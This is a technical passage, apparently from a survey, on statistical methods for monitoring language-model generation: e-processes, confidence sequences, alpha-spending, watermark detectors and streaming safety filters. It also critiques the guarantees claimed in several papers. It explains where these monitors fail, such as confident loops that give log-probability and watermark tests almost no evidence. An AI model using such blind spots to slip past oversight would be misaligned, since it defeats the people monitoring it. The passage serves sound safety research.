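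The closed formula is a poor choice for rare flags because it assumes a variance of 0.25, more than five times the 0.0475 variance of a 5% flag rate. With α = 1%, a one-sided version tuned for 40 chunks needs about 13 flags in those 40 before its lower bound passes 5%, while the likelihood-ratio bet needs nine. Intervals built from betting games adapt to the actual spread of the scores, and in Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's simulations they were much narrower than Hoeffding-type intervals when the variance was small.

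### Which mean the lower bound refers to

The monitor intervenes when the confidence sequence's lower bound on the mean harm score exceeds the tolerated level. If the mean stays at or below that level, the monitor can intervene only when the interval does not contain the mean, which happens in at most a fraction α of generations.

In generated text, each score depends on the words before it, so there is no single fixed mean. The boundary of Howard and colleagues covers this case, because its target is

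μ_t = (1/t) · [E(X_1) + E(X_2 | step 1) + … + E(X_t | steps 1 to t − 1)].

The average of each step's expected score, given the text before that step, describes this one text up to step t. It isn't the average over all texts the model might write or a forecast of how this text will end. The scores may depend on their history in any way.

This changes what goes wrong in the medical example, where the classifier flagged healthy passages in runs. The chance of a flag was 60% after a flagged chunk, which invalidated the e-process. After three flags in a row, the expected scores were 5%, 60% and 60%, so μ_3 is about 42%. A confidence sequence for μ_t can correctly place it above 5%, and the overseer will still have interrupted a good text. The statistical guarantee holds, but "mean score at most 5%" was a bad definition of "fine" for medical text. The guarantee for the betting intervals of Waudby-Smith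 and Ramdas can fail here, because it assumes that the expected score given the past is the same at every step.

A drifting mean also rules out the popular shortcut of intersecting all the intervals so far. When the mean is constant, keeping only the values that lie in every interval often gives an overseer a narrower range. But in a text that starts well and goes bad, the early and late intervals may not overlap, which leaves the intersection empty.

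### Dividing alpha among scheduled looks

Alpha-spending starts from the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one false alarm across several checks is no more than the sum of their individual false-alarm probabilities. Four checks at 0.25% each therefore have at most a 1% chance of raising any false alarm. This is safe but conservative, because the sum counts cases where several checks raise false alarms together more than once.

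Medical statisticians reduced the waste by calculating the joint distribution of the test statistics. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) describes the two classic designs. Pocock's design uses the same cut-off c for the z-statistic at every look, with c chosen so that the probability of ever crossing it is exactly α. With four equally spaced looks and α = 5%, c is 2.36, compared with 1.96 for a single look. O'Brien and Fleming's design uses a constant cut-off for the accumulated sum, which makes the cut-offs for the z-statistic very strict at the early looks and nearly ordinary at the last: 4.05, 2.86, 2.34 and 2.02. Both designs require the number and spacing of looks to be fixed in advance.

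Lan and DeMets relaxed this requirement in 1983 with the spending function, a rising curve A(s) with A(0) = 0 and A(1) = α, where s is the fraction of the maximum amount of data collected so far. At each look, the analyst sets the cut-off so that the probability of any false alarm up to and including that look is at most A(s). Any unused false-alarm probability carries over to the next look. The analyst must fix the curve and the maximum length in advance, but can add or move looks later, provided their timing doesn't depend on the evidence so far. An overseer who checks early because the last passage looked worrying breaks this condition, but an e-process allows such checks.

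### Four looks at the flagged chunks

Suppose the text has at most 40 chunks, or 2,000 tokens, and the monitor checks the total number of flags only after chunks 10, 20, 30 and 40. Let α be 1%. In healthy text with a flag rate of 5%, the total after n chunks follows a binomial distribution.

An equal split gives each look 0.25%. The probability of three or more flags in 10 chunks is 1.15%, and the probability of four or more is 0.10%, so the first cut-off is four. After 20 chunks, the probability of five or more flags is 0.257%, just above 0.25%, so the second cut-off is six. The last two cut-offs are seven and eight.

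A spending function that releases the same 0.25% at each look but carries over the unspent part does better. The first look uses 0.10%, so the second has about 0.40% available, enough for a cut-off of five. The cut-offs become four, five, six and seven.

The usual O'Brien–Fleming spending function allows almost no false-positive probability at the first look, a total of 0.03% by the second, 0.29% by the third and the full 1% by the last. The resulting test requires seven flags at every look. Because the flag count never decreases, this test has exactly the same power as a single test after chunk 40.

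The table compares these schedules with the e-process on troubled text that is flagged at a 30% rate from the first chunk. The last column is an average over the troubled texts that each rule catches.

| Rule | False alarms by chunk 40 | Caught by chunk 20 | Caught by chunk 40 | Average chunk of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process, threshold 100 | 0.53% | 74% | 95.2% | 14.5 |
| E-process, threshold 50 | 0.96% | 80% | 96.6% | 13.2 |
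| Four looks, equal split | 0.20% | 62% | 95.0% | 20.9 |
| Four looks, even spending with carry-over | 0.68% | 77% | 98.0% | 19.1 |
| Four looks, O'Brien–Fleming spending | 0.34% | 39% | 97.6% | 27.3 |

The equal split is worse than the ordinary e-process in both power and speed. Spending alpha evenly with carry-over catches the largest share of troubled texts, 98.0% against 95.2% for the e-process, but its alarm comes 4.6 chunks later on average, or 230 more tokens of bad text. Mathis and Waudby-Smith found the same trade-off in simulations with normally distributed data, where adding looks reduced power only slightly and considerably shortened the expected time to an alarm.

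The comparison favors the schedules because it assumes that every text runs to 40 chunks. When troubled texts end after 15 chunks, the schedule with even spending allows one look and catches 35% of them, while the ordinary e-process catches 57%. An operator could move the looks earlier, but would need to know roughly how long texts tend to be.

Like the e-process, the alpha-spending schedules lose their guarantee if flags on healthy text come in runs. The union bound allows for dependence between looks, but the binomial cut-offs used at each look assume that flags are independent, so runs make them wrong.

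### Sequential-EDFL: spending alpha over segments of a text

The union bound also works with an endless series of checks, as long as the shares shrink fast enough. *Valid Stopping for LLM Generation via Empirical Dynamic Formal Lift* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, October 2025, revised January 2026) combines such a series with e-processes in a method called Sequential-EDFL, which stops generation once the text needs no more tokens. The null hypothesis is therefore that the text still needs more, and a false alarm cuts off an unfinished answer.

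At each token, the method compares the probabilities that the full model and a "skeleton", a deliberately weakened version, give the token. The skeleton might be the same model without the worked examples or retrieved documents in its prompt, or a smaller model. The "lift" is the logarithm of the full model's probability divided by the skeleton's, with negative values set to zero and large values capped at a fixed limit. If the full model gives a token 80% and the skeleton gives it 20%, the lift is ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

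The method then subtracts a running average from the lift, bets on the remainder with twelve different stakes and averages the twelve wealths. If the lift drifts, it resets the wealth to 1 and starts a new segment. Segment j gets the share

δ_j = 6δ/(π²j²),

where δ is the paper's symbol for α. The shares sum to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. With δ = 0.05 they are 0.030, 0.0076, 0.0034 and so on, so the wealth must reach 33 in the first segment, 132 in the second and 296 in the third. Nobody has to know the number of segments in advance. The price is that a text without a reset uses only 61% of its allowance, and the 150-token answers in the experiments averaged only 0.3 resets.

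Akter and colleagues tested the method on six question sets, using GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models. It stopped after 77 to 98 tokens on average, compared with a fixed length of 150. According to the abstract, it used 22–28% fewer tokens than a simpler e-value test, but the token counts in the results give a reduction of 19–23%. Computing the skeleton and the bets added about 12% to the running time.

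Many of the answers the method certified were wrong. The share of all texts that had high lift and an incorrect answer ranged from 13.2% on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, to 22.7% on LegalBench. Among high-lift texts alone, 15% to 26% were wrong. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles too much, the model replied that it causes arthritis, and the method stopped it at token 38 with a high lift. High lift shows that the examples or documents made the model more confident, and confidence is only loosely related to truth. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 18% of high-lift answers were wrong, compared with 31% of low-lift ones. Akter and colleagues also tried delaying each stop until the sentence had ended and the answer had passed a quick check, such as a calculation. Across three of the question sets, this cut the share of texts that were certified and wrong from 18.5%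 to 10.9%.

The guarantee is meant to limit how often the method stops before the answer is "sufficient", meaning complete and the same as the one the model would have given at the end, whether or not that answer is correct. The mathematics does not establish this limit. The main theorem concerns the sum of the lifts minus their expected values given the past. Those differences average zero whether or not the text is finished, so their sum has no particular connection with sufficiency.

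A second theorem, on resets, limits the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches its threshold to δ, and this limit isn't restricted to unfinished texts. If that held for real text, a monitor with δ = 10% would stop at most 10% of generations. In the experiments, it stopped nearly all of them, and only about 2% timed out. The wealth therefore can't be an e-process for the text these models generate.

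Two features of the published algorithm may explain this. First, a valid bet must be fixed before the gambler sees the outcome, but the running average that the algorithm subtracts already includes the current token's lift. Second, the average starts at zero and moves only a tenth of the way towards each new value, so even a constant lift is above average at first. The differences add up to nine times the lift as they shrink towards zero.

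The measured error rates fit this reading. With a target of 10%, the method stopped too early in 11.2% to 14.7% of texts, depending on the question set. Akter and colleagues then multiplied the variance estimate by 1.3 and a further safety margin by 1.5, which lowered the range to 6.9% to 9.8%. Their stopping rule therefore has an error rate tuned by experiment. A valid version would need a null that limits the expected lift while an answer is still unfinished, just as the flagged-chunk test specifies a healthy flag rate. Dividing δ among segments is sound and would work with any valid test inside each segment.

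### Choosing among the three

| | E-process | Confidence sequence | Alpha-spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule of checks | None needed | None needed | Looks must not depend on the evidence |
| Maximum length | Not needed | Not needed, though a likely length helps with tuning | Needed for a spending function |
| Power | 95.2% in the 40-chunk example, with early alarms | The same if built from the same bets, lower with a worst-case variance | Up to 98.0% in the example, with later alarms |
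| Output | Evidence against one null | A range for the mean score | Alarm or no alarm at each look |

The e-process is the natural default for a monitor that only has to decide when to interrupt. A confidence sequence is worth the extra computation if a human reviewer will read the result or if the tolerated level may change. Alpha-spending makes most sense when the overseer can run only a few checks, for example because each one calls a large verifier model.

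Every deployed model has a token limit, so a guarantee for texts of unlimited length covers cases that can't occur. The operator's gain from giving up that guarantee depends on how the limit compares with the detection time. In the flagged-chunk example, a limit of 40 chunks gains almost nothing, because the e-process with threshold 100 already has a false-alarm rate of 0.53% by then, compared with 0.55% with no limit. The lower threshold of 50 in the earlier table is possible mainly because the exact calculation accounts for the overshoot.

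The gain can be larger for intervals. Mathis and Waudby-Smith construct "confidence horizons", which hold at every sample size from a starting point m up to a fixed multiple of m, with no guarantee beyond it. In a simulated experiment with six treatments, monitored from the 500th to the 1,500th observation, these intervals separated the best two treatments at about the 800th, while confidence sequences with no time limit never did. However, the method relies on a large-sample approximation, which became accurate at about 100 observations for skewed data. A monitor that scores every token could start after 100 tokens, but one that scores every 50-token chunk would have to wait for 5,000.

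A finite-horizon method is enough if the length limit is hard and most texts run fairly close to it. In many deployments, however, texts often end well before the limit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, a spending function that releases α evenly has released only 3% of it by token 1,000. If most texts end before then, nearly all of the permitted false-alarm rate goes unused. The operator can choose a curve that spends more at the start, or use an e-process, which needs no forecast of the length. The limit is not hard if a user can ask the model to continue past it, and the guarantee does not cover the extra text.

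## What should the test measure at each step?

E-processes, confidence sequences and alpha-spending all limit how often a monitor rejects a true null hypothesis, but they don't ensure that the null is worth testing. A monitor that checks whether a text has an unusual number of vowels could keep its false-alarm rate below 1% indefinitely and still be useless for safety.

### Two meanings of "fine"

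The outcome null is that the generation will end safely. The process null is that, given the text so far, the expected next score is never above a healthy level μ0. A proof that goes wrong and recovers satisfies the outcome null but may violate the process null. If the score mostly measures fluency, a fluent answer that recommends the wrong dose of a drug violates only the outcome null.

Under the outcome null, an alarm is evidence that the text will end badly if the model continues, which is usually what an overseer wants to know. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) states the null as "the completion is safe" and builds a test martingale from the probability that a partial text will lead to a safe completion. *E-valuator* (2025) compares how likely a verifier's scores are in successful and unsuccessful runs. In practice, both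 approaches need past generations with known outcomes.

Under the process null, an alarm is evidence only that the expected score has exceeded μ0 at some point. The test guarantees that at most a fraction α of all generations trigger an alarm while their expected score has stayed at or below μ0. This doesn't limit how many of the interrupted texts would have ended well. The guarantee doesn't require outcome labels, but the overseer does need a score that rises when a generation goes wrong and a μ0 that good text stays at or below.

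### Why centred log-probability fails

Token log-probability is a convenient score because the model already computes it and it requires no trained verifier. In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) explain why one natural way of using it can't work.

Let p be the distribution from which the model samples its next token, and w the token it draws. The entropy H = −Σ p(v) log p(v) measures how uncertain the model is about that token. Because the model draws w from p itself, the average log-probability is

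E[log p(w) | text so far] = Σ p(v) log p(v) = −H.

The centred score D = log p(w) + H therefore has a conditional mean of zero at every step. If the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, H is 0.325. Drawing the first token gives D = 0.22 and drawing the second gives D = −1.98, so the mean is 0.9 × 0.22 − 0.1 × 1.98 = 0.

The running sum of D is a martingale, so an analyst can use it to build a valid test of the null hypothesis that the tokens come from p. That null is true of everything the model writes, good or bad, so a test with α = 5% will raise an alarm on at most 5% of all generations. If 38% of generations are bad, the test can catch at most 0.05/0.38 = 13% of them, even if every alarm falls on a bad one.

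Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove a related result in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*. As a text sampled from a model gets longer, its average negative log-probability per token converges to the average entropy of the distributions the tokens were sampled from. The proof allows each token to depend on the earlier ones in any way, and only requires that no token with a nonzero probability is too improbable. Mudireddy and colleagues suggest using this result to detect AI-generated text. The sum of D suits that purpose because it can drift when somebody else wrote the words, but an overseer watching the model write already knows that the model is the author.

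The problem is clearest when a model confidently repeats itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from the AIME, a school maths competition. At low temperature, a setting that favours the most likely tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got stuck in a loop in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. They also found that the more often a model repeats a text, the more confident it becomes in repeating it again.

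Suppose the next token in a loop has a probability of 99.9%, with the rest on a single alternative. Then log p(w) is −0.001, H is 0.008 and D is about 0.007. A hundred tokens of this loop move the sum by 0.7, about a third as much as the one unlikely token in the earlier example. If the model always picks the most likely token, that token has probability 1 under p, and D is zero for the whole text.

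The argument applies only if the monitor uses the distribution that the model actually samples from. If the operator lowers the temperature but the monitor still uses the original probabilities, D is positive on average, and the sum drifts upwards on good and bad text alike. Leaving out the centring doesn't solve the problem of loops either, because raw log-probability averages −H, so it falls when the model is uncertain and is highest in a confident loop.

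Ettifouri and colleagues tested a monitor of the centred score on synthetic token streams, 100 of each kind. It raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams and only 42% of the confident loops. At least part of the 63% comes from repeatedly checking a band that is valid at one fixed length, so an anytime-valid band would reduce these false alarms. But no band would make the score sensitive to loops. The monitor caught 42% of them only because the sum crossed the band by chance, and a valid band would catch fewer.

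### A score for repetition and uncertainty

Their replacement score is

a = min(1, 0.7r + 0.3u),

where r measures how much of the recent text consists of recurring phrases and u measures sudden rises in entropy. In a tight loop, r is close to 1 even though the entropy is close to zero, so a is about 0.7.

To accumulate evidence, they multiply together the factors 1 + λ(a − μ0), the bet for scores between 0 and 1 described earlier, so the product is an e-process for the process null. The decoder they actually ran uses a different statistic, modelled on the CUSUM ("cumulative sum") method for detecting changes:

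S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + log(1 + λ(a_n − μ0))).

It raises an alarm when S_n reaches a threshold τ. The floor at zero resets the gambler's wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which helps catch trouble that starts late. In the flagged-chunk example, 20 chunks without a flag reduce the wealth to 0.002, so the raw e-process then takes six flags in a row to reach 100. With the floor, three are enough.

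But the top-ups add money the gambler didn't win, so the game is no longer fair under the null and Ville's guarantee no longer holds. On a long enough healthy text, the gambler gets so many fresh starts that a false alarm becomes almost certain. Ettifouri and colleagues therefore treat τ as a setting whose false-alarm rate they have to measure.

On the synthetic streams, this detector caught every loop and never fired on healthy text or on text that was merely uncertain. The streams were designed to isolate the mechanism, so this is weak evidence about real text. The result on uncertain text also follows from the arithmetic. If u runs from 0 to 1, uncertainty alone can raise the score only to 0.3, which is below the μ0 of 0.41, so the wealth can't grow without some repetition.

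When the alarm fires, the decoder deletes the last k tokens, restores the model's state from before them and resumes with a looser or stricter cut-off for unlikely tokens. After repeated alarms, it also inserts a short instruction to re-check the previous step. The decoder can intervene only a limited number of times.

### Choosing the healthy level

Ettifouri and colleagues tested the decoder on 100 GSM8K problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They ran the model at 16-bit precision and in a compressed 4-bit form, which needs less memory but tends to reason worse.

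The first run used μ0 = 0.15. The average score on healthy text (correct answers that finished within the token limit) was 0.23, so the null was false for ordinary good text. With a stake of λ = 0.5, for instance, a score of 0.23 multiplies the wealth by 1.04 per token, so the wealth passes a threshold of 20 in 77 tokens. The monitor fired on 93–95% of generations, and its alarms identified the bad ones no better than chance.

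They then raised μ0 to 0.41, the 90th percentile of the token scores on healthy text from the same experiment, and re-scored the finished generations. About 38% of the generations were bad. In the 4-bit runs, 61% of the flagged generations were bad, and the monitor caught 46% of all the bad ones. In the 16-bit runs, the figures were 57% and 56%. These figures imply that the monitor now flagged roughly a third of generations. The false-alarm rate was about 20%, four times the nominal 5%.

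The floor may explain part of the excess, but μ0 is also a problem. The 90th percentile is computed over all healthy tokens pooled together, while the null requires the expected next score to be at most 0.41 after every healthy history. As with the runs of flags on medical text, the pooled figure can look acceptable even when the expected score exceeds 0.41 after some healthy histories.

Suppose a correct 500-token solution scores 0.2 on 460 tokens and 0.6 on a stretch of 40, where it copies an equation from line to line. The mean score is 0.23 and the 90th percentile is 0.2, but once the copying has begun, the expected next score is about 0.6. With λ = 0.5, each copied token multiplies the wealth by 1.095, so the floored detector reaches a threshold of 20 after 34 of them and interrupts a correct solution. The raw product would cross the threshold only if the copying began almost at the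 start, because otherwise it would have lost too much wealth on the earlier tokens.

Such stretches are realistic because mathematical reasoning repeats itself a lot. Ettifouri and colleagues found that recurring phrases covered more than 60% of the text even in correct answers. A high percentile can also be lower than the mean. For example, if 95% of scores are 0 and 5% are 1, the 90th percentile is 0 and the mean is 0.05.

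A certified μ0 would have to cover the most repetitive passage that healthy text ever contains. But μ0 can't be raised much, because a loop without any rise in entropy scores at most 0.7, and the bet would never gain on such a loop if μ0 were 0.7 or higher.

### Whether the interventions helped

At 16 bits, the decoder's interventions raised accuracy from 68% to 72%, correcting 11 answers and making 7 correct ones wrong. At 4 bits, they raised it from 63% to 69%, correcting 10 answers and making 4 correct ones wrong. Neither gain is statistically significant (p = 0.48 and p = 0.18). The generations also used 28% more tokens, and Ettifouri and colleagues did not compare the decoder with other uses of those tokens, such as sampling several answers and taking a vote. They attribute the newly wrong answers to the first, uncalibrated alarm, so the accuracy figures seem to describe the monitor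 with μ0 = 0.15 and not the better one.

Repetition was a minor problem on these questions. In the 4-bit runs without intervention, back-to-back repetition made up 0.2% of the text in correct answers and 2.4% in incorrect ones. Far more often, the model failed to stop. It reached the 2,048-token limit in 49% of the incorrect answers, compared with 6% of the correct ones. Even a perfectly calibrated test for repetition would have missed many of these failures.

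*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, scores 64-token windows on six features and compares each window with healthy windows from the same part of a text. This accounts for scores that change with length, but not for scores that depend on what the model has just written. The group no longer describes the statistic as an e-process, and says its threshold has no theoretical false-alarm guarantee.

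With the monitor, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 54.7% to 56.4% over 1,500 generations, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.5 to 2.8 points. Intervening at random moments gave 54.6%, which makes it more plausible that the monitor's timing mattered, although this control intervened less than half as often. On the harder Omni-MATH, accuracy was 16.7% without the monitor and 16.6% with it.

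### Watermarks: a null fixed by a secret key

A null is much easier to specify when the tester controls some of the randomness, as with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of tokens that someone with a secret key can detect. The null is that the text carries no watermark, so an alarm is evidence about who wrote the text, not about whether it is safe.

*Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) uses the Gumbel-max watermark as its main example. At each step, the watermark key and the preceding text determine a pseudo-random number U_w between 0 and 1 for every possible token w. The model emits the token with the largest log(U_w)/p(w). Averaged over the random numbers, each token still appears with its usual probability p(w), but the chosen token tends to have a high U_w.

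The detector recomputes the numbers and looks up Y, the number belonging to the token that appeared. A human writer, or a model without the watermark, chooses tokens without using these numbers, so Y is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the token probabilities were. The test therefore doesn't require an estimate of how healthy text behaves.

*Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (Luo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the wealth by (1 − λ)/(1 − Y)^λ at each token. With λ = 0.5, a token with Y = 0.99 multiplies the wealth by 5, and one with Y = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If Y is uniform, the factor averages exactly 1 for any λ between 0 and 1. The detector only has to store the current wealth, so it can run as the text arrives.

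Su and colleagues ran experiments on simulated text and on the language model OPT-1.3B. Under continuous checking, the e-processes stayed within their false-alarm limit, while the error rate of conventional tests, which add up a score over the tokens, climbed quickly. But some conventional tests had more power when used once at a fixed length.

The null still rests on some assumptions, but they are narrower and easier to check. The random numbers have to be fresh at each step. If a scheme derives them from only the last few tokens, repeated text will reuse the same numbers, so the detector should count each context only once. The software also matters. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) gives an exact guarantee for its formulas, but only numerical checks for the version that approximates them by interpolation.

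Knowing the null distribution exactly doesn't guarantee that a test has power. Su and colleagues prove that the expected growth in log-wealth per token can't exceed the entropy. For tokens with a 90–10 split, the entropy is 0.325 nats, so reaching a wealth of 100 takes at least 14 such tokens on average. When a model is confidently repeating itself in a loop, the entropy is close to zero, so the detector gains almost no evidence.

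### Stopping a chain of thought early

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) uses e-processes to decide when a reasoning model should stop reasoning. After each chunk of reasoning, the method makes the model give a provisional answer. The main signal is stability, the number of consecutive chunks with the same answer, capped at 8 and divided by 8. One e-process gains wealth when the smoothed stability exceeds its own slow moving average, and the method commits to the current answer when that wealth reaches 1/α. A second e-process gains wealth when stability falls, and the method abandons the problem if that wealth grows large enough.

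Unlike Sequential-EDFL, this method fixes each stake before the next result arrives, and its basic theorem is sound. If the expected difference between stability and its moving average is never positive, the first e-process commits with probability at most α. But this null hypothesis only describes the stability signal, and an operator cares whether the answer is right. Stability rises just as much when a model settles on a wrong answer for eight chunks as when it settles on the right one.

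The claim that the method needs no calibration depends on that signal-level null, which fits badly in the measurements by Lee and colleagues. If the null were true, the expected wealth at the end of a chain would be at most 1, but they estimated it at between 158 and 1,118 across 12 combinations of model and maths benchmark. They also prove a weaker bound for when the null fails, equal to α times the expected final wealth. At α = 1%, this bound is between 1.6 and 11, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

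Among chains that would have ended with a correct answer, the method committed early to a wrong one in 36% of cases at α = 10% and in 19% at α = 1%. Making α ten times stricter only about halved the rate of these harmful stops. At α = 10%, the rate ranged from 19% to 61% depending on the model and task.

The method worked well as a practical rule for saving tokens. With at most half of the full token budget, it averaged 57.4% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for the best version of Conformal Thinking, which sets its thresholds using 50 past chains. The gap was much smaller when the methods could commit early but not abandon a problem (56.7% against 54.5%). Thresholds that Conformal Thinking calibrated on one combination also worked poorly on others, while the e-process rule ran on all of them without new data.

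The rule therefore runs without calibration, but setting its error rate requires it. An operator who wants to spoil at most 5% of the chains that would have ended correctly has to try the rule on past chains with known answers to find the α that achieves this. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step when an application needs a strict limit on wrong answers.

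## When does a fixed threshold on each token control false alarms?

In most streaming safety filters, a classifier scores each new token for harm, and the system blocks the text as soon as one score passes a fixed threshold, without accumulating evidence across tokens. Such a rule usually has no limit on its false-alarm rate, because every extra token is another chance to cross the threshold. The exception is a threshold on the value, which is the probability that the text will end safe if the model continues unaltered. If the monitor knows the value exactly, a fixed threshold on it is an anytime-valid test.

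### How streaming filters decide

Li, Sheng and colleagues (*From Judgment to Interference*, 2025) built the Streaming Content Monitor, which reads each token as the model writes it and estimates how much that token contributes to a harmful response. To train it, they had a language model mark the harmful sentences in 29,000 prompt–response pairs, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful.

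The monitor can block at the first token past the threshold, or wait until k tokens, not necessarily adjacent, have passed it (the delay-k rule). Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues picked the k with the best F1 score, an average of those two measures, on validation data.

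Waiting for k flags helps with short texts, but the count never resets. If k is 3 and each token of a healthy text has an independent 0.1% chance of a flag, the false-alarm rate is 1.4% at 500 tokens, 32% at 2,000 and nearly 100% at 10,000. The e-process for flagged chunks avoids this by requiring more flags as the text grows.

The same experiments suggest how much repeated checking can raise the false-alarm rate. Li and colleagues took classifiers trained on complete responses and ran them on every unfinished prefix. The false-alarm rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 classifier rose from 6.7% to 36.8%, even with k chosen to suit it. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it rose from 1.9% to 20.8%. Some of the increase occurred because the classifiers weren't trained on incomplete text. The 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor, which was, flagged 2.3% of benign responses and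 caught 97% of harmful ones.

In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared judging a response by its last token alone with blocking it if any token is flagged. For ShieldHead, an earlier filter, switching to the any-token rule lowered F1 from 0.59 to 0.33 on the WildGuard prompts. The any-token rule flags every response that the last-token rule flags, so it catches at least as many harmful ones, and the drop in F1 must come entirely from added false alarms. Their own filter, Kelp, lost only 0.01. Its training penalises scores that jump between neighbouring tokens, so neighbouring scores tend to rise and fall together, which leaves fewer separate chances of a false alarm.

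### Early alarms and false alarms

*NExT-Guard* describes a filter that needs no token labels. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activations into more interpretable features, and picked the features that differ most between safe and unsafe examples. The filter stops the text when a weighted sum of those features passes a threshold.

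Fang and colleagues also asked people to mark where the unsafe content began in 300 responses. Two filters with token-level training, the Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream, tended to fire before that point, which the researchers attribute to over-reaction to keywords. But all 300 responses turned unsafe, so these early alarms weren't false under the outcome null, and a filter that correctly predicted the unsafe content would also fire early.

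Harmless responses are a better test of the keyword explanation. *PGuard* (2026), Alibaba's report on its filter of the same name, gives the share of these responses that each system blocked. Alpaca and WildChat contain ordinary requests, while XSTest and OR-Bench contain harmless requests that look dangerous.

| Filter | Alpaca | WildChat | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 1.5% | 9.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
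| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| NExT-Guard | 0.4% | 8.1% | 58.4% | 29.9% |
| PGuard (one variant, on Qwen3-8B) | 0.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 6.5% |

Qwen3Guard-Stream fires early but rarely blocks harmless text, so its early alarms look more like correct predictions of harm. The figures for NExT-Guard may understate its performance, because Alibaba's team had to choose the threshold themselves and ran it on a general-purpose model, while its designers mainly used a safety model. On the three response benchmarks that both papers used, NExT-Guard's average F1 was 0.78 in Alibaba's tests and 0.84 in the original ones.

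*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks once per sentence, so it makes fewer checks and has more context for each. The paper reports the false-alarm rate per generation, meaning the share of safe responses that a filter flags at one or more prefixes. SentGuard's rate averaged 7.4% over five benchmarks, with 4.5% on WildGuardTest and 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. GPT-5.5, used as a filter without special training, ranged from 7.4% to 29.3%.

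None of these systems guarantees a limit on false alarms per response. The delay-k rule optimises F1, the operator tunes NExT-Guard's threshold, and SentGuard and Kelp use fixed decision thresholds. PGuard calibrates a separate threshold for each category of risk on held-out data, but a threshold for each category at each position doesn't by itself limit the error over a whole response. A measured false-alarm rate is still useful, but the table shows that it can be many times higher on a different kind of request.

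### The value as a test martingale

V_t is the value after t tokens, and its starting value, p, is the probability that the model answers this prompt safely. Suppose the model answers a prompt 100 times and 80 of the answers end safely, so p = 0.8. Fifty of the 100 answers begin with token A, and 45 of those end safely, so the value after A is 0.9. The other 50 begin with token B, and 35 of those end safely, so the value after B is 0.7.

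Now take the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V. They start at 20/80 = 0.25, and become 5/45 after A and 15/35 after B. Their average over the 80 answers that end safe is

(45 × 5/45 + 35 × 15/35) / 80 = (5 + 15)/80 = 0.25.

The average is unchanged because each group of safe answers contributes the number of unsafe answers that share its opening, and these numbers always add up to 20.

The general argument takes one line more. Let π(w) be the model's probability of choosing w as the next token, and V(w) the value after w. By Bayes' rule, among generations that end safe, w comes next with probability π(w)·V(w)/V_t. The expected next odds among those generations are therefore

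Σ π(w) · [V(w)/V_t] · [(1 − V(w))/V(w)] = Σ π(w) · (1 − V(w))/V_t = (1 − V_t)/V_t.

The last step holds because the average of V(w) over the model's next token is V_t. Dividing by the starting odds gives a process that begins at 1,

S_t = [(1 − V_t)/V_t] / [(1 − p)/p],

and is a test martingale for the null hypothesis that the generation will end safe.

Einbinder and colleagues reach the same result by showing that S_t is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the text so far among unsafe answers to this prompt divided by its probability among safe ones. So S_t is the wealth of a gambler who knows exactly how safe and unsafe answers differ. Their proof assumes that V never reaches 0 or 1. If some token makes an unsafe ending certain, no safe generation contains it, so the sum above leaves it out and the expected odds fall. S_t is then a test supermartingale, and Ville's inequality still applies.

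The value falls below a cut-off c exactly when S_t rises above [(1 − c)/c]·[p/(1 − p)]. Ville's inequality therefore gives

P(V_t < c at any t | the generation ends safe) ≤ [c/(1 − c)] · [(1 − p)/p].

The monitor doesn't need to accumulate anything, because the value already takes the whole text into account.

Counting generations gives the same limit. With c = 0.2, fewer than one in five halted generations would have ended safe, so the monitor halts at most one safe generation for every four unsafe ones. If p = 0.9, then 1,000 generations include 100 unsafe ones, so the monitor can halt at most 25 of the 900 safe ones, or 2.8%. If p = 0.5, there are 500 of each, so it can halt at most 125 safe ones, or 25%.

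This monitor also catches every unsafe text eventually, since the value of an unsafe text is 0 once the text is complete. But the alarm may not come until the last token, after the model has already generated the harmful content.

### Why the cut-off depends on the prompt

The same cut-off gives very different protection to different prompts. The last column below shows the highest cut-off, c = 0.05p/(1 − p + 0.05p), that keeps the limit at 5%.

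| Chance p of a safe answer | Limit with c = 0.2 | Limit with c = 0.05 | Highest c for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.83 |
| 90% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.31 |
| 70% | 11% | 2.3% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 25% | 5.3% | 0.048 |
| 30% | 58% | 12% | 0.021 |
| 10% | none | 47% | 0.006 |

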